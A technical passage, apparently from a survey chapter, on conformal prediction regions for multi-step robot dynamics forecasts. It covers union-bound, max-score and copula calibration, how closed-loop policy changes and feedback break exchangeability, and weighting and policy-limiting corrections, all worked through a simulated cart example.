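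Splitting the miss rate across steps requires many calibration runs. Ten steps at a joint miss rate of 0.1 need at least 99 runs, just as ten separately calibrated variables do, and with exactly 99 the threshold at each step is the largest of the 99 errors. In a simulated street crossing of 60 planning steps, Lindemann and colleagues split a 5% miss rate over only 30 steps because they had too few runs. With their 1,500 calibration runs, splitting it over all 60 would have set each step's threshold to the largest calibration error at that step.

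The regions are also larger than necessary. In a simulation with 20 steps, 2,000 calibration runs and a 95% target, the pedestrians stayed inside every region in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%. *Conformal prediction regions for dependent censored lifetimes* (2026), a paper on survival times, shows that the union bound is loose exactly when two or more misses can occur together. In a rollout they usually can, because a large error at one step carries over to the next.

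Prediction regions that exceed their target coverage on average can still fall short of it in parts of the data. In a simulated ten-step forecasting problem, *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) reports joint coverage of 91.6% overall for union-bound regions, but only 68% and 69% in two of the three parts of the data.

### One score for the whole horizon

A single score for each run avoids the union bound. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, use the largest weighted error,

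$$S = \max(w_1 e_1, \dots, w_H e_H),$$

where $e_h$ is the distance between the predicted and true state at step $h$. If $S \le q$, then $e_h \le q/w_h$ at every step, so one threshold gives a whole sequence of radii. There is only one conformal calculation, and the minimum for a joint miss rate of 0.1 is nine runs, whatever the horizon.

Errors usually grow with the horizon, so with equal weights the last step dominates the score and the early regions become far too large. Outputs on different scales cause the same problem, as *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) points out.

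Cleaveland and colleagues choose the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of $S$ as small as possible on one set of runs. Without the condition on the sum, the solver could shrink every weight towards zero. They write the problem as a linear complementarity program, which is linear except that one of each pair of variables must be zero. Encoding the maximum exactly requires yes-or-no variables, but they prove that dropping these leaves the optimal value unchanged. The threshold then comes from a second set of runs, so the method needs nine runs plus those used to choose the weights.

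Cleaveland and colleagues compared this method with the union bound at a 95% target, over 100 random splits of the data. For simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, they fitted the weights on 50 runs and set the threshold on 596. Joint coverage was 95.6%, compared with 99.5% for the union bound. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, it was 95.3%, compared with 99.3%. The method gave smaller regions than the union bound in both cases, and the reduction was greater for pedestrians. They attribute this difference to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors, since the union bound takes its threshold from much further out in the tail. With at most 646 runs, the union bound's threshold at every step in the pedestrian test was the largest error.

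Fitting the weights on more runs made the F-16 regions slightly smaller but left fewer runs for the threshold, so coverage varied more between splits. A user who already knows how errors grow can avoid this trade-off by setting the weights in advance, without any fitting data. For the cart, these weights are $w_h = 1/\sqrt{h}$.

### Modelling the dependence between steps

A copula is a function that describes how several random quantities depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each one. Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, use one to estimate how much the misses overlap, instead of assuming the worst case as the union bound does. They split the calibration runs in two.

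1. On the first half, they estimate the distribution of errors at each step.
2. They convert each error in the second half to a level between 0 and 1, the share of first-half errors at that step that are smaller.
3. They search for a cut-off level at each step, with the smallest possible sum, such that at least $1-\alpha$ of the second-half runs stay below all their cut-offs. The count includes one imaginary run that always misses.
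4. They convert the cut-offs back to distances, which are the radii.

At a 90% coverage target, the copula method gave much smaller regions than the union bound on several datasets. For cars in recorded traffic, forecast 30 steps ahead, the average area was 68% smaller (about 43% in radius), and coverage was 90.2% instead of 98.8%. For a simulated drone over ten steps, the average volume was 47% smaller. For daily COVID-19 cases over 50 days, the intervals were 33% narrower. The gain is unclear on a simulation of interacting particles, where the copula area was 1.08. The main results list an area of 1.97 for the union bound, but the appendix lists that figure for a different forecasting network and 1.20 for the one in question.

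Sun and Yu also state a theorem that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any calibration set size. Their proof treats the runs as if they had a single ranking, which they don't when each step has its own cut-off. Suppose there are ten steps with independent errors, a large first half, and nine runs in the second half. To reach 90% coverage, the method must cover all nine runs, so the cut-off at each step is the highest of nine levels. A new run stays below the cut-off with probability 9/10 at each step, and at all ten steps with probability 35%, not 90%. The shortfall shrinks as the second half grows. This fits the results, in which the one dataset with only 100 calibration runs fell short of 90% in one of three trials.

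Using the same cut-off for all steps restores the guarantee. Each run's score is then a single number, the highest level it reaches at any step, so the ordinary rank argument applies. Sun and Yu also tried this version, and its coverage and region sizes were similar except on the COVID-19 data, where its intervals were 16% wider. This version amounts to scoring each run by its largest error across the steps, with the scaling taken from the data.

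A copula estimated for one horizon may also fail on a longer one. Sun and Yu forecast 14 days of COVID-19 cases by running a seven-day model on its own output. Reusing the copula from the first seven days gave 88.2% coverage, while re-estimating it gave 90.1%.

### Propagating a one-step bound

A Lipschitz constant $L$ extends a one-step threshold to any number of steps. The score for each calibration run is its largest one-step error, with every prediction starting from the measured state. Nine runs are again enough for a finite threshold $q$, and with probability 90% no one-step error in a new run exceeds it. The worst-case bound for rollouts then applies with $q$ in place of $\epsilon$, so the error after $H$ steps is at most $q(L^H-1)/(L-1)$, or $Hq$ when $L = 1$.

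After ten steps, the bound is 10 times the one-step threshold for $L = 1$, 26 times for $L = 1.2$, 113 times for $L = 1.5$ and 1,023 times for $L = 2$. The table compares the methods on the cart, where $L = 1$ and the departures are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s. The radii are for a joint miss rate of 0.1 over ten steps and a large calibration set.

| Method | Fewest runs | Radius at step 1 (m/s) | Radius at step 10 (m/s) |
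|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 99 | 0.052 | 0.163 |
| Largest error, equal weights | 9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Largest error, weights $1/\sqrt{h}$ | 9 | 0.045 | 0.144 |
| One-step bound with $L=1$ | 9 | 0.051 | 0.51 |

The union bound's true joint coverage here is about 95%. The propagated bound is more than three times as wide as the others at step 10 because it assumes that every error has the maximum size and the same sign. It is most useful when $L$ is below 1, because the bound then levels off, or when there are no long runs to calibrate on.

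### Tightening a plan by the model's error

Forecasts of pedestrians are easier to calibrate than forecasts of the robot itself, because errors in forecasting the robot depend on which actions the planner picks. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) handles this by treating each planning problem as one calibration example. A problem consists of a starting state, obstacles, a goal region and a time limit, and the method assumes that problems are drawn independently from one distribution.

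For each calibration problem, the score is the largest distance between the model's predicted state and the real system's state, over all time steps and every control sequence that solves the problem in the model. The threshold $q$ then bounds the error of every such sequence at once, so the planner may choose any of them. The planner enlarges the obstacles by $q$, shrinks the goal by $q$, and solves this tightened problem using only the model. Any solution also solves the original problem in the model, so the bound applies to it. If the real trajectory stays within $q$ of the plan, it avoids the true obstacles and ends in the true goal.

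Nobody can execute every control sequence, so Natraj and colleagues ran ten per problem, taken from a planner that grows a tree of random motions until one reaches the goal. This weakens the theorem, because the plan the robot finally follows need not be among the sequences they tried. Calibration also takes many runs on the real system, 1,000 for 100 problems.

The tests used two simulated vehicles among five random obstacles, with targets from 30% to 90% and 100 new problems for each. In every setting, a car that moved 5 to 20% slower than its model stayed within $q$ of its plan more often than the target required. The other vehicle was a drone flying in a vertical plane under random disturbances, with a neural network as its model. About 55% of the drone's plans succeeded without tightening. With tightening, about 80% succeeded at the 30% target and all of them at the 90% target.

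These success rates count only problems where the planner found a plan, and it found fewer plans as $q$ grew. The theorem averages over all problems, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate among the solved ones. With a 90% target and plans for only 60% of problems, up to a sixth of the plans could fail without violating the guarantee. The method also uses a single radius at every step, so the start of a plan gets the same margin as its end.

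### When did the model go wrong?

A miss at step 8 of a rollout is evidence that the model stopped matching the system at some point in those eight steps, not necessarily at step 8. Suppose a fault begins after the cart's third step and slows it by an extra 0.03 m/s at each step. With the weights $1/\sqrt{h}$, the accumulated drift first exceeds the radius at step 8, when the drift is 0.15 m/s and the radius is 0.128 m/s. Noise can make the first miss come earlier or later.

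One-step errors are better for identifying when a fault began, but they can miss a small fault. The same fault produces one-step errors of about 0.03 m/s, each with only a 14% chance of exceeding the joint threshold of 0.051 m/s. The chance that at least one of the errors in the seven faulty steps exceeds it is about two-thirds, whereas the rollout error has about an 85% chance of exceeding its threshold at step 10.

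A sudden jolt has the opposite effect. If someone shoves the cart and adds 0.2 m/s at step 4, the one-step error is large at step 4 and normal afterwards. The rollout error stays near 0.2 m/s through step 10, so the bounds keep missing even though the model is accurate again from step 5. Several consecutive misses in one rollout may therefore come from a single event, and so may misses in overlapping rollouts, since up to ten of them contain the jolt.

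The radii also affect when the first miss appears. Equal weights make early regions wide and late ones narrow, which tends to move the first miss towards the end of the horizon.

Lindemann and colleagues prove that the union bound also covers every one-step forecast in a run, each made from the latest observation. They use this to guarantee safety for a planner that replans at every step, and a monitor can use the same thresholds to narrow down when a fault began. A monitor that tracks both rollout and one-step errors, with half of the target miss rate assigned to each, can use the rollout error to detect slow drift and the one-step error to locate sudden changes. Neither gives advance warning, because an error can be computed only after the system reaches the state being forecast. If a cart predicts ten times a second, a ten-step forecast takes a second to check, and by then the planner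 has already acted on it.

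## Why closed-loop control breaks the guarantee

A robot that plans with a learned dynamics model runs in closed loop because its controller chooses actions from the model's predictions, and those actions determine which states come next. The calibration data were usually collected under different control, such as by a human operator or an earlier controller. The model's errors in operation are then not exchangeable with its calibration errors, even if neither the model nor the physics has changed.

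### Occupancy, policy and transition kernel

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, write the probability of a state $s$, an action $a$ and a next state $s'$ as a product of three factors:

$$P(s, a, s') = d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,K(s' \mid s, a).$$

The state occupancy $d$ is how often the system is in each state. The policy $\pi$ is how often the controller picks each action in each state. The transition kernel $K$ is the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For the cart, $d$ includes the share of time it spends at 1 m/s, $\pi$ includes how hard the controller brakes at that speed, and $K$ is how the wheels and the floor respond to braking.

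A learned dynamics model approximates only $K$, but the nonconformity scores also depend on $d$ and $\pi$, which determine how often the system enters conditions where the model is inaccurate. A new policy also changes the occupancy, though with a delay. If a new controller accelerates the cart harder, only the actions differ at the first step, but a few steps later the cart is moving at speeds it seldom reached before.

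| What happens | What differs from calibration |
|---|---|
| All calibration steps come from one run | No factor in the long run, but the steps depend on each other |
| A different controller takes over | $\pi$, and through it $d$ |
| The controller uses the threshold | $\pi$ and $d$, which now depend on the calibration data |
| Other agents react to the controller | $K$, if the predictor's inputs leave out the controller's own behaviour; otherwise $d$ and $\pi$ |
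| The floor, load or hardware changes | $K$, and through it $d$ |

Only the last row is a change in the cart's own dynamics.

### A planner that drives faster

Suppose the cart's velocity errors depend only on its speed and are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 m/s in slow states and between 0.1 and 0.3 m/s in fast states. In the calibration runs, 10% of the steps are fast. With a large calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.1 m/s, because all slow errors fall below it and all fast errors above it.

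Now suppose a planner takes over and drives fast 40% of the time. Every fast step is a miss, so coverage falls to 60%. The model is unchanged, and so is $K$, because a given speed and command still produce the same errors. Mittal and Gupta measured a drop of this kind, from 90% to 55%, on recorded motions of a real robot arm with the model held fixed. A planner that drove fast only 4% of the time would get 96% coverage.

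A rise in misses therefore doesn't prove that the dynamics have changed. If the cart keeps its old controller but a wet floor pushes the error above 0.1 m/s on a third of the slow steps, the miss rate is $0.1 + 0.9/3$, which is again 40%. An engineer can separate the two cases by counting misses at each speed, but only if they know that speed is the variable to sort by. Slow steps produce no misses under the new planner, just as in calibration, while a third of them are misses on the wet floor.

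A change of policy can also hide a real change in the dynamics. If wear increases low-speed errors so that they range from 0 to 0.11 m/s, and the planner never drives fast, about 9% of steps are misses, which is below the 10% the user accepted.

### Calibration steps from a single run

Coverage can also fall when all three factors stay the same. Suppose the cart still drives fast 10% of the time but changes speed so rarely that each stretch lasts thousands of steps. An engineer takes every calibration step from one stretch. Nine times in ten that stretch is slow, and the resulting threshold of 0.09 m/s covers 81% of later steps. One time in ten it is fast, and the threshold of 0.28 m/s covers 99%. Coverage therefore averages 83% instead of 90%.

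The engineer may have thousands of calibration steps, but they were all recorded at one speed, so more steps from the same stretch would not help. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compares a robot's data to a time series whose distribution may drift as daylight fades or sensors degrade. In that case, the steps depend on one another and the factors that affect them also change.

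### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss without assuming anything about how the data points depend on each other. Their bound uses the total variation distance $d_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let $R$ be the list of the $n$ calibration scores followed by the new score, and let $R^i$ be the same list after the $i$-th calibration score and the new score swap places. For split conformal prediction,

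$$P(S_{n+1} \le q) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(R, R^i).$$

The proof extends the rank argument. A position is high if its score is above the $k$-th smallest of all $n+1$ scores, where $k$ is the conformal rank. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ positions are high, for any data. The new score is a miss only if the last position is high. Swapping the last position with position $i$ changes the probability of this by at most $d_{TV}(R, R^i)$, and after the swap the last position is high exactly when position $i$ was high before. Averaging over all positions bounds the miss probability by $\alpha$ plus the average distance. If the scores are exchangeable, swaps don't change their distribution, so the distances are zero and the usual guarantee holds.

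For independent data, Barber and colleagues show that each distance in the sum is at most $2\delta - \delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the distributions of one calibration score and the new score. For the cart, $\delta$ is 0.3, because the share of slow errors falls from 90% to 60%, so the bound guarantees only 39% coverage. A simpler argument, which Mittal and Gupta use in one of their proofs, gives a tighter bound here. If the new score is independent of the calibration data, the threshold can be treated as a fixed number. The probability that a score stays below a fixed number differs between the two distributions by at most $\delta$, so coverage is at least 90% minus 30%, or 60%. The cart's coverage is exactly 60%, so $\delta$ alone can't give a better guarantee.

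Coverage depends on the distance between the old and new score distributions. If the cart moves to another aisle, every position it visits is new, so the total variation distance between the old and new state distributions is 1. But if the errors don't depend on the aisle, the scores have the same distribution as before and coverage stays at 90%.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by replacing total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. Coverage depends only on whether a score lies below a number, and this distance measures only differences of that kind. Suppose one data logger rounds errors to even thousandths and another to odd thousandths. Their scores never coincide, so the total variation distance is 1, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is tiny. For the faster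 planner, both distances are 0.3.

A user rarely knows either distance before deployment, and Barber and colleagues concede that the guarantee is meaningless if the distance is very large. They also note that, without further assumptions, nobody can predict whether a shift will lower or raise coverage.

### A threshold that changes the actions

The faster planner would have driven the same way whatever the threshold was. A shield or planner that sets its safety margin from the threshold behaves differently, because the calibration data then affect the actions and therefore the errors that the threshold is supposed to bound. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

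1. The data are independent draws from one distribution.
2. The data that happened to be drawn determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The new input comes from that distribution, and its outcome follows the same law as before.

Their main example is protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes the next protein to measure, but they also list autonomous driving. In ordinary covariate shift, the new input may come from a different distribution but is independent of the calibration data. Feedback removes that independence, so the argument that treated the threshold as a fixed number no longer holds.

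For example, suppose the calibration set has nine runs with one error each, so the 90% threshold is the largest of the nine errors. As before, 10% of the runs are fast. The probability that none of the nine is fast is $0.9^9$, or 39%, and in that case the threshold is below 0.1 m/s. Suppose the planner uses this narrow margin to drive fast on 40% of its runs, and drives fast on 10% when the threshold is higher. Average coverage is then 54% when the threshold is below 0.1 m/s and 96% when it is above, or 79.5% overall.

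A planner that ignored the threshold but drove fast equally often, on 21.6% of runs, would have 82.9% coverage. The actual planner has lower coverage because it drives fast most often when the threshold is too small. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) makes the same point about choosing between policies. Earlier conformal methods can give valid regions for a policy fixed in advance, but using those regions to select the policy introduces a dependence that the guarantee does not allow for.

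Recalibrating on new data after each change of planner doesn't remove the feedback loop. When the cart drives fast 40% of the time, the correct 90% threshold is 0.25 m/s. If the wider margin slows the planner so that only 5% of its steps are fast, the next calibration gives a threshold of about 0.095 m/s. The margin shrinks, and the planner speeds up again. If it returns to 40% fast driving, coverage is 57%, slightly lower than before the first recalibration.

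*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of feedback with a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. The score is the disagreement between the actions the policy proposes for four wordings of the same instruction, not a dynamics model's prediction error. When disagreement is low, the controller carries out a whole sequence of actions before looking at the scene again, but when disagreement exceeds the threshold, it looks again after a single action.

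The threshold was calibrated for a 10% exceedance rate on runs that replanned on a fixed schedule. On new runs with that schedule, 15.6% of the scores exceeded it, perhaps because the calibration runs were all successful and came from other tasks. With the adaptive controller, 33.3% of the scores exceeded it. This controller replans more often in states with high disagreement, so these states make up more of its data. The increase appeared within every task, which rules out a different mix of tasks as the cause.

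Feedback can also reduce errors. Huang and colleagues study policies that take the current threshold as an input. Their example is a robot that slows down when its errors grow, which makes the scene easier to interpret. They assume that if the threshold stays high for long enough, the policy will bring its miss rate below the target. The cart would satisfy this assumption if a high threshold made it drive slowly, because its errors at low speed never exceed 0.1 m/s.

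### Other agents that react

How often a pedestrian steps aside for a cart depends on how the cart drives. Suppose a pedestrian steps 0.3 m aside whenever the cart passes within 2 m, and otherwise stays within 0.1 m of the forecast. If the cart passed that close in 5% of the calibration runs, the 90% threshold is at most 0.1 m. If a planner uses this threshold and passes that close on half of its runs, the pedestrian will be outside the prediction region on at least half of all runs.

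The predictor's inputs determine which factor has changed. If it forecasts from the pedestrian's past motion alone, its $K$ is an average over everything the cart might be doing, and this average changes with the cart's policy. The street-crossing planner of Lindemann and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming that the robot does not influence the pedestrians. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the predictor the car's state and planned actions as well as the pedestrian's state. The pedestrian's reaction is then part of a fixed $K$, and a change of policy only changes which situations occur, though the predictor still needs calibration for those situations.

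*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian for 50 steps of 0.1 s. The pedestrian moves away from the car, more strongly when the car is closer, but the forecast deliberately leaves out this reaction. The target was for the pedestrian's whole path to stay within the predicted radius in 90% of runs. With a radius of about 0.54 m, calibrated only once, at the start, coverage fell to nearly zero. A radius that accounted for the reaction settled near 0.78 m and kept coverage at the target.

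When the radius was recalibrated after each round of runs and used for the next plan, coverage again dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. The drop was so steep because the pedestrian's random motion is small, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 m in each direction after five seconds. Runs under the same plan therefore have similar errors, and a new plan can push almost all of them over the threshold at once. However, a pedestrian who leaves the region does not necessarily get hit, and in this simulation the unmodelled motion is away from the car.

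Their second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, showed no such collapse. The other five had learned to avoid collisions alongside quadcopters that did the same, so changes in one vehicle's margin hardly altered their flight. Recalibrating after each round was enough to keep coverage, and none of the four rules they compared led to a collision. When several robots all adjust their margins, each robot's update can change the others' errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same circular dependence between the bounds and the trajectories.

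### Whole runs under a fixed policy

Whole runs remain exchangeable if the same controller produces all of them in the same environment, from starting conditions drawn independently from one distribution. Errors within a run can depend on each other, because each run counts as one calibration example. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) relies on this for a controller that estimates its state from incomplete measurements. Each run's score is its largest estimation error, and the guarantee assumes the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed-loop process. Computing the scores requires the true state, so calibration must take place where instruments can record it.

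The controller may use its own predictions, and even a safety margin, as long as the margin is the same in every run. Suppose the planner keeps a margin of 0.15 m/s throughout the calibration runs, and these give a threshold of 0.25 m/s. That threshold is valid for monitoring a planner that keeps the 0.15 m/s margin, but not one that adopts 0.25 m/s as its new margin. Likewise, Li and colleagues claim the conformal false-alarm rate only for a version of their system that computes disagreement on a fixed schedule and never uses it to choose the actions.

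If a monitor stops the cart at the first miss, the probability of a stop in a normal run is still at most $\alpha$, because the run is identical to one without a monitor until that moment. The guarantee does not cover the steps after a backup controller takes over, because the calibration runs contained no such steps.

If the controller and the starting conditions are fixed, the occupancy can change only if the transition kernel does. If far more than a share $\alpha$ of new runs then exceed the threshold, that is evidence that the world has changed, unlike in the earlier example, where the planner had only sped up. The change may be outside the cart, however. If the warehouse hires people who walk faster than the previous staff, forecasts of their positions will miss more often even though the floor and the wheels have not changed.

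## Recalibrating for a new policy or a bounded shift

The faster planner's coverage fell to 60% because the 0.1 m/s threshold was right for a cart that drives fast on 10% of its steps, and this planner drives fast on 40%. An engineer who knows how the planner will drive can work out the right threshold from the old errors. An engineer who knows only a limit on how much conditions will change can choose a threshold large enough for the worst case within that limit. If the controller's behaviour depends on the threshold, the engineer can change the two together, one step at a time, and allow for the effect of each step.

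### Weighting the calibration errors

Weighted conformal prediction, which Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each calibration error a weight that reflects how much more or less common its state and action will be in operation. The weight is the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions. In the factorisation into occupancy, policy and transition kernel, an unchanged kernel cancels, which leaves

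$$w(s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

For a new state and action $x=(s,a)$, the threshold is the smallest calibration score $q$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i:\,S_i\le q} w(x_i)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)+w(x)\Big].$$

If no score satisfies it, the threshold is infinite. With equal weights, the formula gives the ordinary conformal rank.

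The proof adapts the rank argument to independent data. Suppose we know all $n+1$ examples but not which one is new. Each is equally likely to be new if there is no shift, but under a shift, the probability that example $i$ is new is proportional to its density under the new distribution times the densities of the others under the old one, and therefore to $w(x_i)$. The new score therefore stays within the weighted 90% point of the $n+1$ scores with probability at least 90%. The formula replaces the unknown new score with infinity, which can only raise the threshold.

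For the cart, fast steps get a weight of $0.4/0.1 = 4$ and slow steps get $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$. Among 1,000 calibration steps, the 900 slow ones have a total weight of 600 and the 100 fast ones have 400. Reaching 90% of the weight takes all the slow errors and about 75 of the fast ones, so the threshold is about 0.25 m/s, which is correct for this planner.

The threshold now depends heavily on a small number of errors. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, is a common measure of how much data remains after weighting, and it is 500 for these 1,000 steps. With only 19 calibration steps, 17 slow and two fast, a new fast step would hold 17% of the total weight, which is more than the 10% miss rate, so its threshold would be infinite.

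Weighting also requires overlap, meaning the old policy must sometimes have visited every condition the new one visits. Suppose the planner spends 20% of its steps at 2 m/s, a speed the cart never reached during calibration. The ratio's denominator is then zero at that speed, and reweighting the old errors cannot show how the model behaves there. Weighting could still give 90% coverage on the other 80% of steps, but this guarantees only 72% overall.

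### Estimating the ratio

If both controllers choose actions at random with known probabilities, the engineer can compute the policy part of the ratio exactly. The occupancy part is harder, because it depends on where the new controller takes the system. Mittal and Gupta estimate both parts at once with a classifier. They mix states and actions from the old and new distributions and train the classifier to tell them apart. If $h(x)$ is its estimated probability that $x$ came from the new distribution, and $\rho$ is the share of new examples in the mixture, the weight is

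$$\hat w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

With equal numbers of steps from each source, a perfect classifier would give a fast cart step a probability of $0.4/(0.1+0.4)=0.8$ of being new. The odds of being new are 4 to 1, so the weight is 4, as before.

Mittal and Gupta also bound the coverage lost to estimation error. Wrong weights are still the right weights for some other distribution, $\hat Q$, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ under $\hat Q$. Moving from $\hat Q$ to the true new distribution $Q$ lowers it by at most the total variation distance between them:

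$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-d_{TV}(Q,\hat Q).$$

Suppose the classifier gives fast cart steps a weight of 3 instead of 4. These weights would be right for a planner that drives fast a third of the time, and the distance between that planner and the true one is 0.067. The bound therefore guarantees 83% coverage. With the resulting threshold of 0.24 m/s, actual coverage is 88%.

### A world model with a constructed shift

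Mittal and Gupta tested the method on a published world model that takes two camera frames and a robot action and predicts features of the next frame. They kept the model frozen and used 192 one-step transitions from 15 recorded episodes in which a Franka robot arm folded, picked up or pushed objects. The score was the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed features.

They created the shift by resampling. They ranked the transitions by the size of the arm's commanded movement and scaled the ranks to a number $g$ between $-1$ and $1$. Each transition had probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda g}$ in the calibration distribution, which favours small movements, and to $e^{+\lambda g}$ in the deployment distribution, which favours large ones. The model's errors tended to be larger for larger movements, with a correlation of 0.80 between $g$ and the score. For each $\lambda$,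 they drew 500 calibration transitions and 10,000 test transitions, and repeated this 50 times. The coverage target was 90%.

| Shift strength $\lambda$ | Total variation distance | Coverage without weights | Coverage with learned weights | Coverage with weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
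| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

At the strongest shift, the exact weights ranged from 0.05 to 20 and gave 91.0% coverage, almost the same as the learned weights. Capping the weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but it increased the distance between $\hat Q$ and the true distribution from 0.9% to 18.7%, and coverage fell. A larger effective sample size is therefore not evidence of a better threshold. Mittal and Gupta also derive a coverage bound from the classifier's training loss, which an engineer could estimate without knowing the true ratio. The bound guaranteed only 66.5% to 72.4% coverage because it assumes the worst case for how close the classifier's output can come to certainty.

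The experiment was designed to satisfy the correction's assumptions, so its result is good evidence that the correction works when they hold. Every transition could occur under both distributions, which guaranteed overlap. A transition had the same outcome whichever distribution drew it, so the transition kernel could not change. The classifier's only input was $g$, and logistic regression on $g$ has exactly the form of the true ratio. An engineer who changes a real policy would have to estimate a ratio over camera features and seven-dimensional actions without knowing which of these inputs matter.

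The 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws also came from the same 192 transitions, so the test included no new transitions, and no robot ran a new policy. Drawing independently removed the dependence between steps of the same episode. Mittal and Gupta list the controlled resampling as a limitation and note that the guarantee covers single steps, not whole trajectories.

### Weights by distance

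*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) weights calibration errors without estimating a ratio. Its controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. For each planned state and action, a calibration error at distance $d$ gets the weight $\rho^{d}$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, so nearer errors count more. The weighted quantile scales an ellipsoid whose shape comes from a neural network that predicts the spread of the model's error.

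System level synthesis then optimises the plan together with the feedback corrections that keep the system near it. It computes a tube around the plan that contains the true state as long as every model error stays in its ellipsoid, and the planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

The guarantee comes from Barber and colleagues' bound on coverage without exchangeability, which multiplies each total variation distance by the weight of the corresponding error. Srinivasan and colleagues limit these distances by assuming that the error distribution changes by at most a constant times the distance between two state-action pairs. This smoothness assumption replaces the overlap assumption, but it is hard to check where there are no data. The distance between state-action pairs also adds metres to radians, so the weights depend on the units.

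The threshold becomes infinite when the calibration data are too far from the planned point. Srinivasan and colleagues split a 10% miss rate over 15 planning steps, which leaves 0.67% per step. Since the planned point has weight 1, the calibration weights must add up to at least 149 for the threshold to be finite. With $\rho=0.5$, 2,250 errors at distance 1 have a total weight of 1,125, but at distance 4 their total weight is only 141, so the threshold is infinite.

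All experiments were simulations. In one, a car had to cross a region missing from the training data, where its steering and acceleration behaved differently. The method reached the goal in all 10 runs, compared with 9 for a version with spherical error bounds and 8 for a planner without error bounds. With the method, a 12-variable quadcopter succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 for the planner without bounds. One of the method's two failures was a numerical problem that caused no collision. If the method were no better than the planner without bounds, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 24% of the time for the car and 8% for the quadcopter. Planning took 130 ms per step instead of 54 ms for the car, and 222 ms instead of 63 ms for the quadcopter.

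In another test with unfamiliar dynamics, the errors lay outside the ellipsoids at first. They returned inside only as the controller added its recent errors to the calibration set. This happened faster when the original set was smaller, because the new errors then had more influence. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that adding these errors may break the independence their analysis assumes.

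### Limiting the policy instead

An engineer can also keep the threshold and restrict the policy. Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is known to be acceptable and an optimised policy $\pi_t$ that nobody has tested. It deploys a compromise,

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big),$$

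so that no action becomes much more likely than it was under the safe policy. A small $\beta$ gives back the safe policy and a large one gives the optimised policy.

The method chooses $\beta$ by increasing it from the smallest value and stopping before the new policy's estimated risk exceeds the accepted risk. At each value, it estimates that risk by reweighting the losses recorded under earlier policies and adding a worst-case loss for the action not yet taken. Suppose the cart's runs are either fast or slow, and the loss is 1 if the error exceeds 0.1 m/s, which happens on every fast run and no slow one. The safe policy drives fast on 10% of runs and the optimised one on 40%. With $\beta=2$, the proportions before normalising are $\min(0.6, 1.8)=0.6$ for slow and $\min(0.4, 0.2)=0.2$ for fast, so the cart drives fast on $0.2/0.8=25\%$ of runs. With plenty of data and an accepted risk of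 25%, the method would stop at $\beta=2$.

The expected loss is then at most the accepted risk plus a term that is small if replacing one calibration example hardly changes $\beta$. Computing the exact weights means summing over all possible orderings of the data, which takes too much computation, so the implementation approximates them. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out that the guarantee covers only the average risk and requires exact weights. They propose an alternative that, as data accumulate, keeps the chosen policy's risk below the limit with high probability.

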